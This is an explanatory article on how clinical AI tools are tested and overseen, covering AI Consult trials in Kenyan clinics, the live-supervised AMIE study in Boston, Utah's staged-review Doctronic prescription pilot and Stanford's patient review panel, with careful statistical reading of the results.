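OpenAI makes the model that Penda was testing. It also paid for the study, chose the doctors who rated the visits, and took part in the analysis and writing. Seven of the 18 authors worked there. Blinding the doctors and publishing the analysis code leaves less room for bias, but outsiders can't rerun the analysis because privacy rules keep the patient data closed.

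Patients in the two groups reported similar recovery. Penda phoned them eight days after the visit and reached about 39%. Of those, 3.8% in the AI group said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it.

Better prescribing could look like worse care if quality is measured by how many patients go elsewhere for more care. In the follow-up, patients who had received medicines the doctors judged inappropriate were less likely to do so (7.9%) than patients who had received only appropriate ones (12.3%). Someone who expected an antibiotic and left without one may well try another clinic.

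### The trial with patients' outcomes

A stricter test, reported in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), began four days after the rollout ended. Its main outcome was what happened to patients over 14 days of follow-up. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI had given Penda computing credits and technical advice for building the tool, but had no role in the trial. Two authors hold stock options in Penda.

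The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at all 16 clinics to work with AI Consult (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. These patients gave written consent for the trial, whereas the 2025 study had relied on Penda's general consent form. The consent process explained that clinicians would have help from an AI tool, but patients did not know which group their officer was in.

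Treatment failure meant coming back with unresolved symptoms, needing unplanned emergency or higher-level care, or suffering a safety event such as a missed diagnosis, a wrong prescription or death. Researchers phoned patients on days 3 and 14. Two of a panel of six Kenyan family physicians then judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's trial group.

Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). An odds ratio below 1 favours the tool, but the interval includes 1, so the trial did not show a benefit. In absolute terms, the estimate ranges from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

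### How the adjustment reverses the result

The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of non-failures. Using the raw counts, the odds ratio is (102 ÷ 4,591) ÷ (94 ÷ 4,560), or 1.08, which slightly favours working without the tool. Adjusting for the clinic and the officer lowered it to 0.77.

The reversal is possible because the two groups of officers split their patients differently between clinics. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 trial patients saw an officer with the tool and 401 saw one without it. At Pipeline, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where officers with the tool saw more of their patients, the raw comparison makes the tool look worse than it is.

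An example with two invented clinics shows how this works:

| | With the tool | Without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A, sicker patients | 30 failures in 1,000 (3.0%) | 16 failures in 400 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B, healthier patients | 3 failures in 400 (0.75%) | 10 failures in 1,000 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 33 failures in 1,400 (2.4%) | 26 failures in 1,400 (1.9%) |

The tool cuts the failure rate by a quarter in each clinic, but the overall failure rate is higher with the tool because most of the patients treated with it were at clinic A. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. The adjusted analysis in effect compares patients within the same clinic and then combines the results, and it adjusts similarly for differences between officers.

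The adjusted figure is the better estimate, and it was the trial's main analysis. But it rests on 196 failures across 16 clinics and 103 officers, fewer than two per officer, so relying on a shift from 1.08 to 0.77 would be unwise. Agweyu and colleagues also report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average.

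Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant. The 23% is the estimated reduction in the odds of treatment failure after adjustment. Slightly more patients in the AI group actually had a treatment failure, so the article's description could easily mislead readers.

### What officers did with 1,000 red alerts

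The panel of family physicians also reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 40 neutral, 31 somewhat unsafe or inappropriate, and 11 unsafe and inappropriate. The 42 alerts in the last two groups (4.2%) gave advice that could have made care worse.

The officers' responses worried the panel far more, and it judged 716 of them unjustified. Officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232, so at least 484 of the unjustified responses followed it fully or partly. Many officers probably acted on some of a sound recommendation and left out the rest.

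A sample of red alerts can't show which dangers the software missed, because it includes only cases the software flagged. An automated grader shouldn't choose the answers that physicians check for the same reason. Safety reports from the 2025 rollout describe some of the misses. In one case AI Consult didn't suggest a safer alternative to a medicine unsuitable in early pregnancy, and in another it missed a positive test for a stomach infection.

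Agweyu and colleagues call the tool safe in the trial's abstract. Reviewers linked none of the 33 hospital admissions and deaths during the trial to it. This is reassuring, but by the rule of three, no linked events among 4,693 patients is compatible with a true rate as high as about 1 in 1,600. At Penda's 1,000 visits a day, that rate would mean four or five serious events a week. Agweyu and colleagues accept in their discussion that the trial was too small to detect rare harms.

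### Better notes, similar outcomes

The panel also rated the notes from 2,000 visits. The odds of a better rating were about 1.7 times as high with the tool for each of the diagnosis, the treatment plan and the completeness of the note. Patients' outcomes did not clearly improve.

The trial may have been too small. Agweyu and colleagues designed it to detect a halving of the failure rate, which was ambitious for software that gives advice. The comparison group's failure rate was the 2% they had planned for, although they say failures were rarer than expected. On similar assumptions, detecting a fall from 2.0% to about 1.5% would take roughly 40,000 to 50,000 patients. Hospital admissions and deaths are rarer still, and the researchers estimate that detecting modest differences in those would take more than 100,000.

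A related explanation is that most of these patients would have recovered anyway. In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, co-author Alastair Denniston points out that much of primary care deals with conditions that clear up with little treatment. The 2025 study supports this, since doctors found treatment errors in about half of the visits, while only about one patient in fifty in the trial had a treatment failure. An unnecessary antibiotic for a cold is an error, but the patient usually gets better, so removing a modest share of such errors would hardly change the failure rate.

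Alternatively, the notes may have improved more than the care. Officers could copy AI Consult's suggestions into the record, so a note could contain a better plan without the patient's treatment changing much. The trial's more concrete measures support this explanation. Among patients with a fever, 76% received antibiotics with the tool and 79% without it. New diagnoses of high blood pressure and of malnutrition in children were also similar in the two groups. Some of these comparisons involved only a few hundred patients, so they could have missed a real effect. However, spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 US cents per patient, which suggests that at least some prescriptions changed. This saving was larger than the 4 cents it cost to run the model.

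The two groups may also have been too alike. They worked in the same clinics, where one officer in the earlier rollout had noticed "a ripple effect on non users of AI". Many officers in the comparison group had probably used AI Consult before the trial, since Penda had offered the first version at every clinic and had just finished trying out the second. If officers learn to avoid mistakes by using the tool, as the falling share of red first checks suggests, some in the comparison group would have brought those habits into the trial.

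The trial also did not add any incentives for officers to act on the alerts. In the rollout, showing officers the alerts had little effect until Penda started coaching them, and the 716 unjustified responses suggest that the same problem persisted. The trial is a fair test of the software as a clinic might use it without special effort, but it is weaker evidence of what the software could achieve with the coaching that produced the 2025 results.

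Low event rates and self-limiting illness seem enough to explain the lack of a clear benefit, even if the tool does improve care. But the trial can't rule out the possibility that much of the improvement was in the notes rather than in the care itself. A larger trial could check this by recording the medicines patients received and the referrals they completed, instead of relying on ratings of the notes.

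It would also need to follow patients for longer than 14 days. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer in Nairobi, told Michigan Public about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose. Njeri thought it was a cold until a yellow alert flagged his raised heart rate. Njeri listened to his heart, heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. Without the alert he would have gone home, and if his cold had cleared within two weeks, the visit could have counted as a success.

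## Supervising an AI that interviews patients before a clinic visit

Only the clinical officer saw AI Consult's advice. When a chatbot interviews patients directly, a doctor who reads the transcript the next day can't take back what the patient has already read. One safeguard is for a doctor to watch every conversation as it happens. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tried this in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, using AMIE, the Google medical model from the cardiology trial described earlier.

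Google Research and Google DeepMind built AMIE, and their parent company, Alphabet, paid for the study. It took place between April and November 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, whose doctors supervised the conversations. The version studied ran on Gemini 2.5, a general language model, with no extra medical training. Between messages, AMIE updated a summary of the patient, a list of possible diagnoses and a list of what it still needed to ask. After taking the history, it suggested possible diagnoses for the patient to discuss with a clinician.

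### Who could take part

The study was open to adults who already belonged to the practice and had booked an urgent care visit for one main problem. Clinic staff had judged that none needed emergency care. Patients also had to speak English as their main language and have an account on the practice's online portal and a laptop or desktop computer. The researchers excluded patients they knew to be pregnant, because of the ethics board's rules, and those with mental health complaints, because nobody had tested AMIE on psychiatric problems.

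Patients received an information sheet that set out the risks and explained that refusing would not affect their care. Those who took part gave written consent and knew that a doctor would be watching. The researchers first offered $25 for the conversation and raised this to $50 when recruitment was slow.

### What the supervisor could see and do

Up to five days before the visit, the patient joined a video call, shared their screen and opened the chat. One of seven trained internal medicine doctors stayed on the call, with camera and microphone off, and read the conversation as it appeared. The supervisor had to interrupt it for any of four reasons:

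- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- serious distress over the conversation with the AI
- anything in the conversation that the supervisor thought could cause clinical harm
- a request from the patient to stop

The supervisor saw each message on the patient's screen at the same time as the patient. Live supervision could therefore limit the harm from a dangerous message but couldn't stop the patient from reading it.

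When the chat ended, the supervisor spoke to the patient on the same call, addressed concerns and corrected any errors. Research staff then sent the transcript and a summary, including the possible diagnoses, to the clinician who would see the patient, who was always someone other than the supervisor. AMIE also wrote a management plan (proposed tests, treatment and follow-up), which the researchers withheld from patients and clinicians and used only for comparison.

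The first ten patients served as a pilot. Recruitment then paused, as planned, while hospital staff reviewed all the data, including the transcripts, to check that the supervision worked. They did not change the protocol.

### No stops in 100 conversations

Of the 114 patients who started the conversation, 100 finished it, and 98 of those went on to see a clinician. Technical problems and departures from the protocol accounted for 12 of the 14 unfinished sessions. The other two patients had concerns the study meant to exclude, one related to pregnancy and the other to mental health. Screening missed them because it relied on the reason for the visit recorded by the clinic, which differed from what each patient wanted to discuss. These misses would matter more if nobody were supervising the conversations.

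No supervisor stopped a conversation, but by the rule of three, the true rate of stops could still be up to about 3%. At that rate, supervisors would have stopped about 44 conversations if patients had used AMIE before all 1,452 of the clinic's urgent care visits during the study. After 50 encounters, engineers replaced Gemini 2.5 Pro with the faster Gemini 2.5 Flash because responses had become slow. For each model alone, the upper limit is about 6%, which still rules out a stop in one conversation in ten.

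Supervisors stepped in with remarks three times, during or just after the chat. One asked about symptoms to rule out an emergency, which the patient did not have. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected AMIE for placing a past operation in the future. None of these counted as a stop, but without a supervisor, all three patients would have gone without the clarification. Three in 100 is compatible with a true rate between 0.6% and 8.5%.

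The study can't show how well AMIE recognises emergencies, because no patient in it went on to emergency care. Patients who knew a doctor was watching may also have behaved differently. Brodeur and colleagues suggest, for example, that these patients were less likely to challenge the chatbot with claims from the internet.

### Diagnoses and plans compared with the clinicians'

Eight weeks after each visit, three doctors who hadn't seen AMIE's output worked out the final diagnosis from the patient's record. The first seven diagnoses on AMIE's list included the final diagnosis, or a very close match, in 88 of 98 cases (90%). AMIE's first diagnosis was right in 55 (56%). In 52 cases no diagnostic test had confirmed the final diagnosis, so AMIE's list was compared with a clinician's judgement.

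Panels of three doctors then rated the diagnoses and plans without knowing which came from AMIE. The table counts cases out of 98, using the middle of the three ratings:

| Quality | AMIE: top mark | Clinicians: top mark | AMIE: unfavourable | Clinicians: unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of diagnoses | 59 | 66 | 4 | 3 |
| Plan: appropriateness | 64 | 74 | 4 | 0 |
| Plan: cost-effectiveness | 66 | 86 | 4 | 0 |
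| Plan: practicality | 73 | 91 | 2 | 0 |
| Plan: safety | 86 | 87 | 2 | 0 |

Only the differences in cost-effectiveness and practicality were statistically significant. When the panels compared plans side by side, they preferred the clinician's in 26 cases and AMIE's in 25, and rated 47 pairs equal.

The two plans rated unfavourably for safety could easily be due to chance, but they matter for any decision about supervision. AMIE's full plans never reached a patient, so the absence of stops is not evidence that patients could safely receive them.

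The clinicians had the advantage of being able to examine the patient and read the medical record, and many had also read AMIE's transcript. Blinding may have helped AMIE, because the researchers shortened the longer list of diagnoses in each pair, which was usually AMIE's. A language model also rewrote every plan to have exactly two steps each for tests, treatment and follow-up. This could hide that a plan included too many tests, though the team checked 270 rewritten outputs for changes in meaning.

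The blinding was only partly successful. Raters guessed which output was AMIE's in 84% of cases and were right in 59% of all cases, so about 70% of their guesses were correct, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

### What patients and clinicians thought

Patients' attitudes towards AI improved after the conversation and were still better after the clinic visit. Most rated AMIE highly for politeness, listening and explaining, but fewer than half were confident that it would keep their information confidential, and fewer than half found it honest and trustworthy. Patients also rated its empathy lower than the doctors who read the transcripts did, which is a reason to have patients evaluate such systems themselves. Patients completed the survey after the debrief, so their ratings may partly reflect the supervisor's help.

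In 16 of the 60 surveys that clinicians returned, the clinician had not had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. In 75% of the other 44, the clinician found it helpful for preparing, and in 57% the clinician thought it had probably or definitely changed what they did. In one, the clinician rated it somewhat harmful. The unread transcripts are a gap in the safeguards, because those patients could arrive with a list of possible diagnoses that their clinician had never seen.

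### What the transcripts showed engineers

Doctors rated no conversation unfavourably for the accuracy of its clinical information, although a supervisor had to correct the date of an operation. Engineers would not have found this fault from the ratings. One possible cause is that the model's training data ended in January 2025, so an operation a few months later could look like a future event. If so, engineers could probably fix the fault by giving the model the current date.

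The researchers also tracked how AMIE's list of possible diagnoses changed from message to message. They used another Gemini model to extract the probability AMIE gave each diagnosis and to judge whether the diagnosis was correct. In successful conversations, the list was much more accurate after the first exchange and improved with further questions, but in unsuccessful ones, more questions didn't help. AMIE became more confident in both, and its confidence did not predict whether it was right.

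Sending a doctor only the conversations in which the model is unsure would reduce supervision, but on this evidence it would miss many of the wrong diagnoses. The evidence is thin, since AMIE's list missed the diagnosis in only ten cases and a model from the same family did the grading. Brodeur and colleagues also conclude that showing clinicians the model's reasoning is unlikely to improve their diagnoses.

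### Whether live supervision can be reduced

A shortage of primary care doctors is one of the main arguments for systems like AMIE, but live supervision occupies a doctor for the whole conversation, before the patient has seen their own clinician. Live supervision makes sense for an early study, but in routine care it would use up the doctors' time that these systems are meant to save. Brodeur and colleagues expect further supervised studies to show which cases AI could handle with lighter oversight.

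Doctors can supervise the AI without watching every conversation live. Doctors rate each reply from Mo, a chatbot run by the company Alan Health, within 15 minutes. In an earlier simulation, AMIE took the history but gave its diagnoses and plan only to a supervising doctor. Withholding the diagnosis until a doctor has reviewed it seems a better first step than watching fewer conversations, because patients are most likely to act on a diagnosis.

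More conversations in which no one had to stop the AI would justify lighter supervision only for similar patients and the same model. The Boston results can't support it for pregnant patients or people with mental health problems. The study also left out people who only have a phone, and it included a smaller share of older patients than the clinic usually sees. For these groups, and after any major change to the model, full supervision would be sensible until there is new evidence.

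### Utah's plan for prescription renewals

Utah has a contract that reduces human review of an AI system in stages. Since January 2026, the system, from the company Doctronic, has assessed requests to renew prescriptions. Patients verify their identity, photograph the medicine's label, and answer questions about side effects, allergies and other medicines. The AI then recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the request to a doctor. It can't renew controlled drugs, start a new medicine or change a treatment plan.

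The list of 191 drugs is less cautious than those limits suggest, since it includes antidepressants, contraceptives and two blood thinners, apixaban and rivaroxaban. According to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal laws don't technically allow AI to handle prescriptions, but Utah waived the requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it won't intervene.

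The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What doctors review |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every decision, before a renewal goes to the pharmacy |
| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every decision, afterwards |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

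The company has to measure how often doctors agree with the AI and, from phase two, how often patients and pharmacists ask for a doctor's review, but the agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), officials promise that phase two will begin only after "consistent safety" in phase one, but they give no figure for that either. The state can cancel the pilot at any time, but nobody has said what result would make it do so.

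It is also unclear how many cases will be reviewed in phase two. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, published in August 2026, describes a check of 10% of cases, but the agreement requires doctors to review every case. The state can amend the plan in writing.

Random sampling, as in phase three, tracks common faults well but often misses rare ones. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 renewals in a month and two are dangerous. A 10% sample has a 19% chance of including at least one, and a 5% sample has about a 10% chance. Other safeguards would have to catch most such errors. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI and can refer it to a doctor. Patients must consent to take part, can ask for a doctor at any point, and are told how to complain to the state.

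### Early results and their limits

The pilot was still in phase one in August. Utah had published results from the first five months in May, and they work out as follows for every 1,000 requests:

| AI's decision | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Renew: 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Pass to a doctor: 280 | 193 | 87 (thought the AI overcautious) |

A second doctor then reviewed the cases where the first had wanted more information, and usually considered the renewal appropriate. The agreement rate rose from 91% to 97% when approval by either doctor counted as agreement. This method could only raise the figure, because no second doctor checked the renewals that the first had approved. The 91% figure is fairer, though some of the remaining 9% probably reflects ordinary differences between doctors.

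Both figures come from Doctronic's own doctors, who judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the reviewer might not know anything was missing. Access to the patient's health record would help, and the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether to require it. The State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a presentation to the state's Medical Licensing Board, lists changes to the pilot that include stronger requirements on records, outside validation of the company's data and the removal of one drug from the list.

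According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, nobody had reported a serious safety incident to the state about three months into the pilot. The company rated the risk in its disagreement cases as minor to moderate at most. Outside testers found weaknesses when they tried to misuse the system, but the office judged that the system's protections greatly limited the danger to typical users. The office acknowledged that it had no robust evidence of benefit yet.

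### The dispute over reducing review

In April, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) called for the pilot's immediate suspension. Its members had learned of the agreement only after the system went live. They argued that every renewal is a clinical decision, because a doctor may need to adjust the dose or notice that the medicine has stopped working. They also warned that patients who skip this assessment can stay on the wrong treatment for months or years.

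The state refused the next day, saying that a doctor was still reviewing every renewal. That is a good answer for phase one, but the board's argument applies mainly to the later phases, when a patient could receive a renewal before a doctor reviews it. The state and the board have since set up a joint working group.

The American College of Physicians has urged the board to oppose any move to autonomous renewals without independently validated evidence that they are safe and effective. This is a reasonable condition, and the state's independent evaluation could meet it if outside doctors also review a random sample of the renewals that Doctronic's doctors approved. In TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns of "scope creep", in which a vendor makes significant changes to an accepted tool without facing the same scrutiny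 again.

Utah expanded its wider programme in October by approving three more pilots, which cover prescription renewals, acne care and physical therapy after childbirth (Stevens, 2026, *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*). In the acne pilot, an AI from Nolla Health will write patients' first prescriptions, with three stages of physician review (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). All three pilots could eventually operate without human review (Vaidya, 2026, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women’s health*). Only two months before Utah approved them, Doctronic's simpler renewal pilot was still in its first phase.

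## Patients as reviewers of hospital AI at Stanford

Stanford Health Care, Stanford University's hospital system in California, asks patients for their views before it introduces an AI tool. STAT's *How Stanford patients help expose ‘fault lines’ in health AI adoption*, published in May 2026, reports that Stanford had been doing so for a year and a half. One of the people Stanford consults, Eric Gries, cared for his wife while she had an implanted heart pump and then a heart transplant.

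### The panel's place in the hospital's review

Every AI tool proposed at Stanford must go through a Fair, Useful, and Reliable Model (FURM) assessment. A university team, the Healthcare Ethical Assessment Lab for Artificial Intelligence (HEAL-AI), carries out the ethical part. Its directors are Michelle Mello, the law and health policy professor who warned of scope creep in Utah, and Danton Char, an anaesthetist for children with heart disease.

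HEAL-AI's *Patient Partner Panel* describes 10 volunteers who joined in autumn 2024 from the hospital's existing programme for patients and families. They differ in health, disability, race, age and profession. Some had long careers in computer science, while others were new to AI. The lab trained them in the basics and pays them for their time. The lab's page describes meetings in groups of four every couple of months. Stanford Law School's *The Importance of Engaging Patients in Health Care AI Governance* (2026) reports 14 members and monthly focus groups, so the panel's size or meeting schedule may have changed.

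The lab starts an assessment with an interview to learn how the tool works and where it will fit into care. It then interviews the tool's developers, the clinicians planning its introduction, the staff who will use it, and patients, usually 8 to 10 people in all. Members of the focus group receive a plain-English explanation of what the tool does, why its proposers want it, what is known about its performance, and how it might affect patients and staff. They discuss possible problems on a moderated video call. Every panel member can suggest changes to the draft report, and a group of AI ethics experts checks it for gaps.

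The lab aims to finish within 30 days. According to HEAL-AI's *Our Process*, the report then goes to the Data Science Executive Committee, which decides whether the hospital will use the tool. The lab says it sometimes helps the hospital decide against using a tool. The panel can therefore influence a project but cannot stop one.

### Three tools and what patients had at stake

HEAL-AI's *Resources* includes three example ethics reports. They cover an AI scribe called Copilot, a tool called RadiRead that helps radiologists write imaging reports, and software that predicts whether the hospital could overturn an insurer's refusal to pay and drafts the appeal letter.

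Patients are present while the AI scribe records their visit. Stanford Health Care's *What Is DAX Copilot?* says that they will be notified before recording starts and that the software can tell friendly chitchat from important health information. How it makes that distinction matters to patients. Someone who mentions a granddaughter's wedding may be making small talk or explaining why they need to be able to stand for an hour by June. A doctor who checks the note for clinical facts could reasonably leave the wedding out.

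Patients may never see the insurance tool's output, but it could still cost them money. If staff used the prediction to choose which refusals to contest, a patient with a weak case and a very large bill might get no appeal. Engineers could show that the predictions were accurate without anyone asking whether the odds of winning should decide who gets help. A different problem with RadiRead is that a patient reading the final report can't tell which sentences the radiologist wrote and which the radiologist only approved.

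Stanford Health Policy's *STAT Features Stanford’s Ethical Assessment Lab for AI in Health Care* quotes STAT's description of patients "reshaping tech decisions from alert fatigue to missed diagnoses and overnight blood draws". Patients might be the first to raise overnight blood draws, since they are the ones woken for them. Mello says that people with long experience of the hospital can point out problems in the workflows where AI is being introduced. Yesil (2026), in *Patients Are Auditing Hospital AI Tools*, a second-hand account of STAT's reporting, adds worries that automated summaries will lose personal nuance and that screens will replace human contact.

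These descriptions list the topics of patients' concerns but don't connect them to specific changes in a tool. Mello, Nag and colleagues (2026), in *Engaging Patients in AI Governance*, conclude that involving patients is feasible and valuable. Two of the four authors run the lab and the other two are patient representatives, so their conclusion comes from inside the programme. A log of each concern, who raised it first and what the hospital did about it would be stronger evidence, because it would show how often patients found problems that clinicians and engineers had missed.

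### Setting aims and acceptable risks

Patients can help evaluate clinical AI by deciding what it is for and which risks are acceptable, by rating its outputs, and by reporting harm once it is in use. Stanford's panel mainly does the first. For example, the lab asks members how a predictive tool should balance false alarms against missed cases.

Suppose a hospital has software that picks out patients who can safely skip a routine overnight blood test. The hospital has to choose a threshold, and these invented figures show the results for 1,000 patients:

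| Threshold | Patients left to sleep | Problems found late |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 300 | 1 |
| Lenient | 600 | 3 |

The lenient threshold lets 300 more patients sleep through the night but delays the discovery of two more problems. Engineers can calculate these figures, and clinicians can say how dangerous a late discovery would be, but neither group is trained to judge whether the trade-off is worth it. Patients may disagree about that, but they are the ones who lose the sleep and bear the risk.

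Sometimes the dispute is over whether patients want the output at all. *Machine learning-assisted prognosis prediction and surgical decision-making for glioblastoma*, a July 2026 study, interviewed patients, caregivers and neurosurgeons about software that predicts how long someone with an aggressive brain cancer will live and how well they will function. The interviewers told participants that the model was 90% accurate for life expectancy and 94% accurate for a standard score of functioning. Higher accuracy would not settle whether a particular patient wants to hear the forecast, or how much it should count in a decision about surgery.

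Stanford's panel hears about a tool after a team has proposed it, and sometimes after a pilot has begun. By then patients can influence how the hospital uses the tool, but they have little say over which problem it addresses. *A qualitative Interview Study Investigating Patient, Health Professional, and Developer Perspectives* recommends involving patients throughout development. Interview studies like this one are good evidence of what people want from AI, but they can't show that tools built with patients' help are safer.

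### Rating the same outputs as clinicians

AuntMinnie's *Rubric safeguards patient-friendly AI-generated imaging reports* describes a rubric that Stanford researchers developed to check AI-written imaging reports for patients. Evaluators score each report from one to three on clarity, content, certainty, tone and length. Lay people and radiologists agreed almost perfectly on the overall safety grades, with an alpha of 0.87.

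The team also used a rule to decide from the scores whether to release the report. The rule matched radiologists' judgement in 95.8% of evaluations and lay people's in 91.2%. Lay people therefore disagreed with it about twice as often, and a hospital that tested the rule only on radiologists would have overestimated how well it fits lay readers. Lay evaluators may also read more calmly than patients waiting to learn whether their cancer has spread.

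Other comparisons have found wider gaps. In Boston, patients who talked to AMIE rated its empathy lower than did doctors who read the transcripts. *Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised British study in which participants judged a written example of a consent conversation. When the example involved AI, 87.6% thought the consent was valid, but only 59.5% were satisfied with it. When the same exchange was attributed to a junior doctor or a surgeon, more than 93% were satisfied.

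That difference of more than 30 points came from who people thought they were dealing with. The words were the same, so a clinician checking their accuracy could not have found the cause. It is debatable whether the difference should count against the AI. The lower satisfaction may not matter much if the aim is to convey the risks of an operation, but it matters a great deal if patients who feel dismissed stop asking questions. The participants were also reacting to a description, and a person facing surgery might respond differently.

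Hospitals often collect patients' ratings of AI later than clinicians' ratings. In a Stanford pilot of AI-drafted explanations of scans and laboratory tests, clinicians rated the drafts and suggested improvements. Applied Radiology's *Stanford Tests AI Tool to Help Clinicians Explain Imaging and Lab Results* reports that the researchers advised considering patients' perspectives in future evaluations. This order seems wrong for a tool meant to help patients understand their results, although clinicians do need to remove factual errors before patients see any drafts.

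### Telling patients, and asking them

*Ethical Obligations to Inform Patients About Use of AI Tools* (2025), a paper by the lab's directors, cites surveys in which 63% of Americans strongly wanted to be notified when AI is involved in their care, and only about a third trusted health systems to use AI responsibly. In *Your doctor may already be using AI* (2026), Handler, Nair and colleagues found that only one in four Americans were comfortable with their doctor using AI, and that views may not follow the usual divisions.

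The lab's directors say the hospital can ask patients, tell them, or do neither. This choice involves several legal questions. Koliou and colleagues distinguish between whether the patient consents to the treatment, whether AI's part in the advice matters to that decision, and whether the patient's data is used lawfully. A patient could agree to an operation but object to a company storing a recording of the conversation about it.

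California's Assembly Bill 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals and clinics to label AI-generated messages about a patient's clinical information and to explain how to reach a human. Messages that a licensed clinician has read and reviewed are exempt. The exemption relies on clinicians catching errors, but doctors in the Baltimore simulation missed most of the planted ones. Patients might read a reply more sceptically if they knew AI had drafted it, yet providers don't have to tell them once a clinician has reviewed it.

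The effect of a notice depends on what it contains. HTN's *Ambient AI study shows patients likely to self-censor* (2026) covers a study of 103 patients and 18 clinicians at a large American academic centre. About 75% of patients were comfortable with an AI scribe, rising to 81.6% when they had basic information about it, a difference of about seven people. More detail, such as which company processes the recording and how long the company keeps the data, could just as easily make patients less comfortable. A hospital that gave only the reassuring facts would be persuading patients more than informing them.

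Surveys measure what people say they want, which is weaker evidence than counts of how many read a notice or decline a tool. Without a count of refusals, which the Hawaii scribe pilot lacked, it is hard to know whether patients considered the choice or simply agreed because their doctor asked.

A choice also requires an alternative that doesn't use AI. Offering one is simple enough for a scribe, but it may be impractical to switch off a sepsis score for one inpatient, and refusing it could deprive that patient of a useful warning. It therefore seems reasonable to ask before recording a conversation, and to give general notice of background software that staff check. Neither replaces testing. The Greenwall Foundation's *Navigating AI in Health Care* includes the argument that informed consent can't replace standards for safety, efficacy and equity. If a fracture detector misses a quarter of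 fractures at the local hospital, patients can't discover this themselves, so agreeing to its use doesn't protect them from the fault.

### Explanations

An explanation protects patients only if they understand it and it is still correct. Koliou and colleagues report that GPT-4 simplified consent forms from 15 American medical centres, lowering their median reading level from grade 13.9, roughly that of a university student, to grade 8.9. In a Korean study of liver surgery, a model's edits shortened sentences and improved two readability measures, but reviewers gave the descriptions of risk lower ratings. None of the studies that rewrote consent documents with AI showed that patients understood more.

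Lee (2025) used 500 CT and MRI reports rewritten with a language model to look for the point at which simplification goes too far. Lee is concerned that an oversimplified report can lose clinical accuracy, which would undermine the informed consent it was meant to support. "There is a spot on your lung" is easier to read than a radiologist's sentence about a small nodule that probably needs only a follow-up scan, but it could frighten the patient or leave out what they have to do next.

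The best results come from older methods in which the patient takes an active part. In one review, 11 of 13 interactive digital tools improved comprehension, as did all three approaches where clinicians tested patients' understanding or asked them to explain the information back. A hospital could use an AI-written summary and still have a nurse ask the patient to explain the operation in their own words, which would also expose errors in the summary.

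Patients may also want an explanation of the AI system itself, since clearer medical information would not resolve concerns about data security. In a simulated conversation about tonsil surgery, 86% of participants found the information clear, but only 42% felt reassured about the security of their data.

### Reporting harm and correcting mistakes

Once a tool is in use, patients can notice things that staff can't. According to HTN, patients are more likely to censor themselves about mental health, sexual health and illegal activity when an AI scribe is recording. If a patient doesn't mention a drug habit because of the recording, the sentence-by-sentence check that Tortus's doctors carried out would find no omission, since the habit was never in the transcript. Only the patient knows what was left out, so the hospital would have to ask, perhaps in an anonymous survey.

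A hospital that waits for complaints will miss most problems. Suppose a scribe's notes contain 50 serious errors in a month. If 40% of the affected patients read their notes, half of those recognise the error, and one in five of those reports it, the hospital will receive two reports. The percentages are invented, but multiplying several modest percentages always gives a small one. Few complaints are therefore weak evidence that a tool is safe. Researchers in the Kenyan trial avoided this problem by phoning patients to ask how they were.

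Patients can also report only what they can see. They can spot a wrong medicine when they read a note, but they usually can't tell when a sepsis alert has failed to go off. Patients in England have the right to correct their records, which works best for facts they know well, such as an allergy or the date an illness began, and less well for errors in the doctor's reasoning.

Patients should be able to report problems easily, and their reports should reach someone who can trace the output. A patient who complains that "the computer got my medicines wrong" may not know whether the cause was the AI scribe, an old list or the doctor. If the complaints department records the complaint as poor communication, engineers may never hear of it. Telling patients which tools were used in their visit would make their reports more useful.

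### How far a small panel can represent patients

Ten volunteers from an existing hospital programme are not a random sample of patients. They have the time to attend, speak enough English to follow a technical discussion, and were already willing to work with the hospital. Even a random panel would miss some views. If one patient in ten has a particular concern, a random panel of four has a 34% chance of including anyone who shares it. The chance is 65% for a panel of 10 and 77% for 14.

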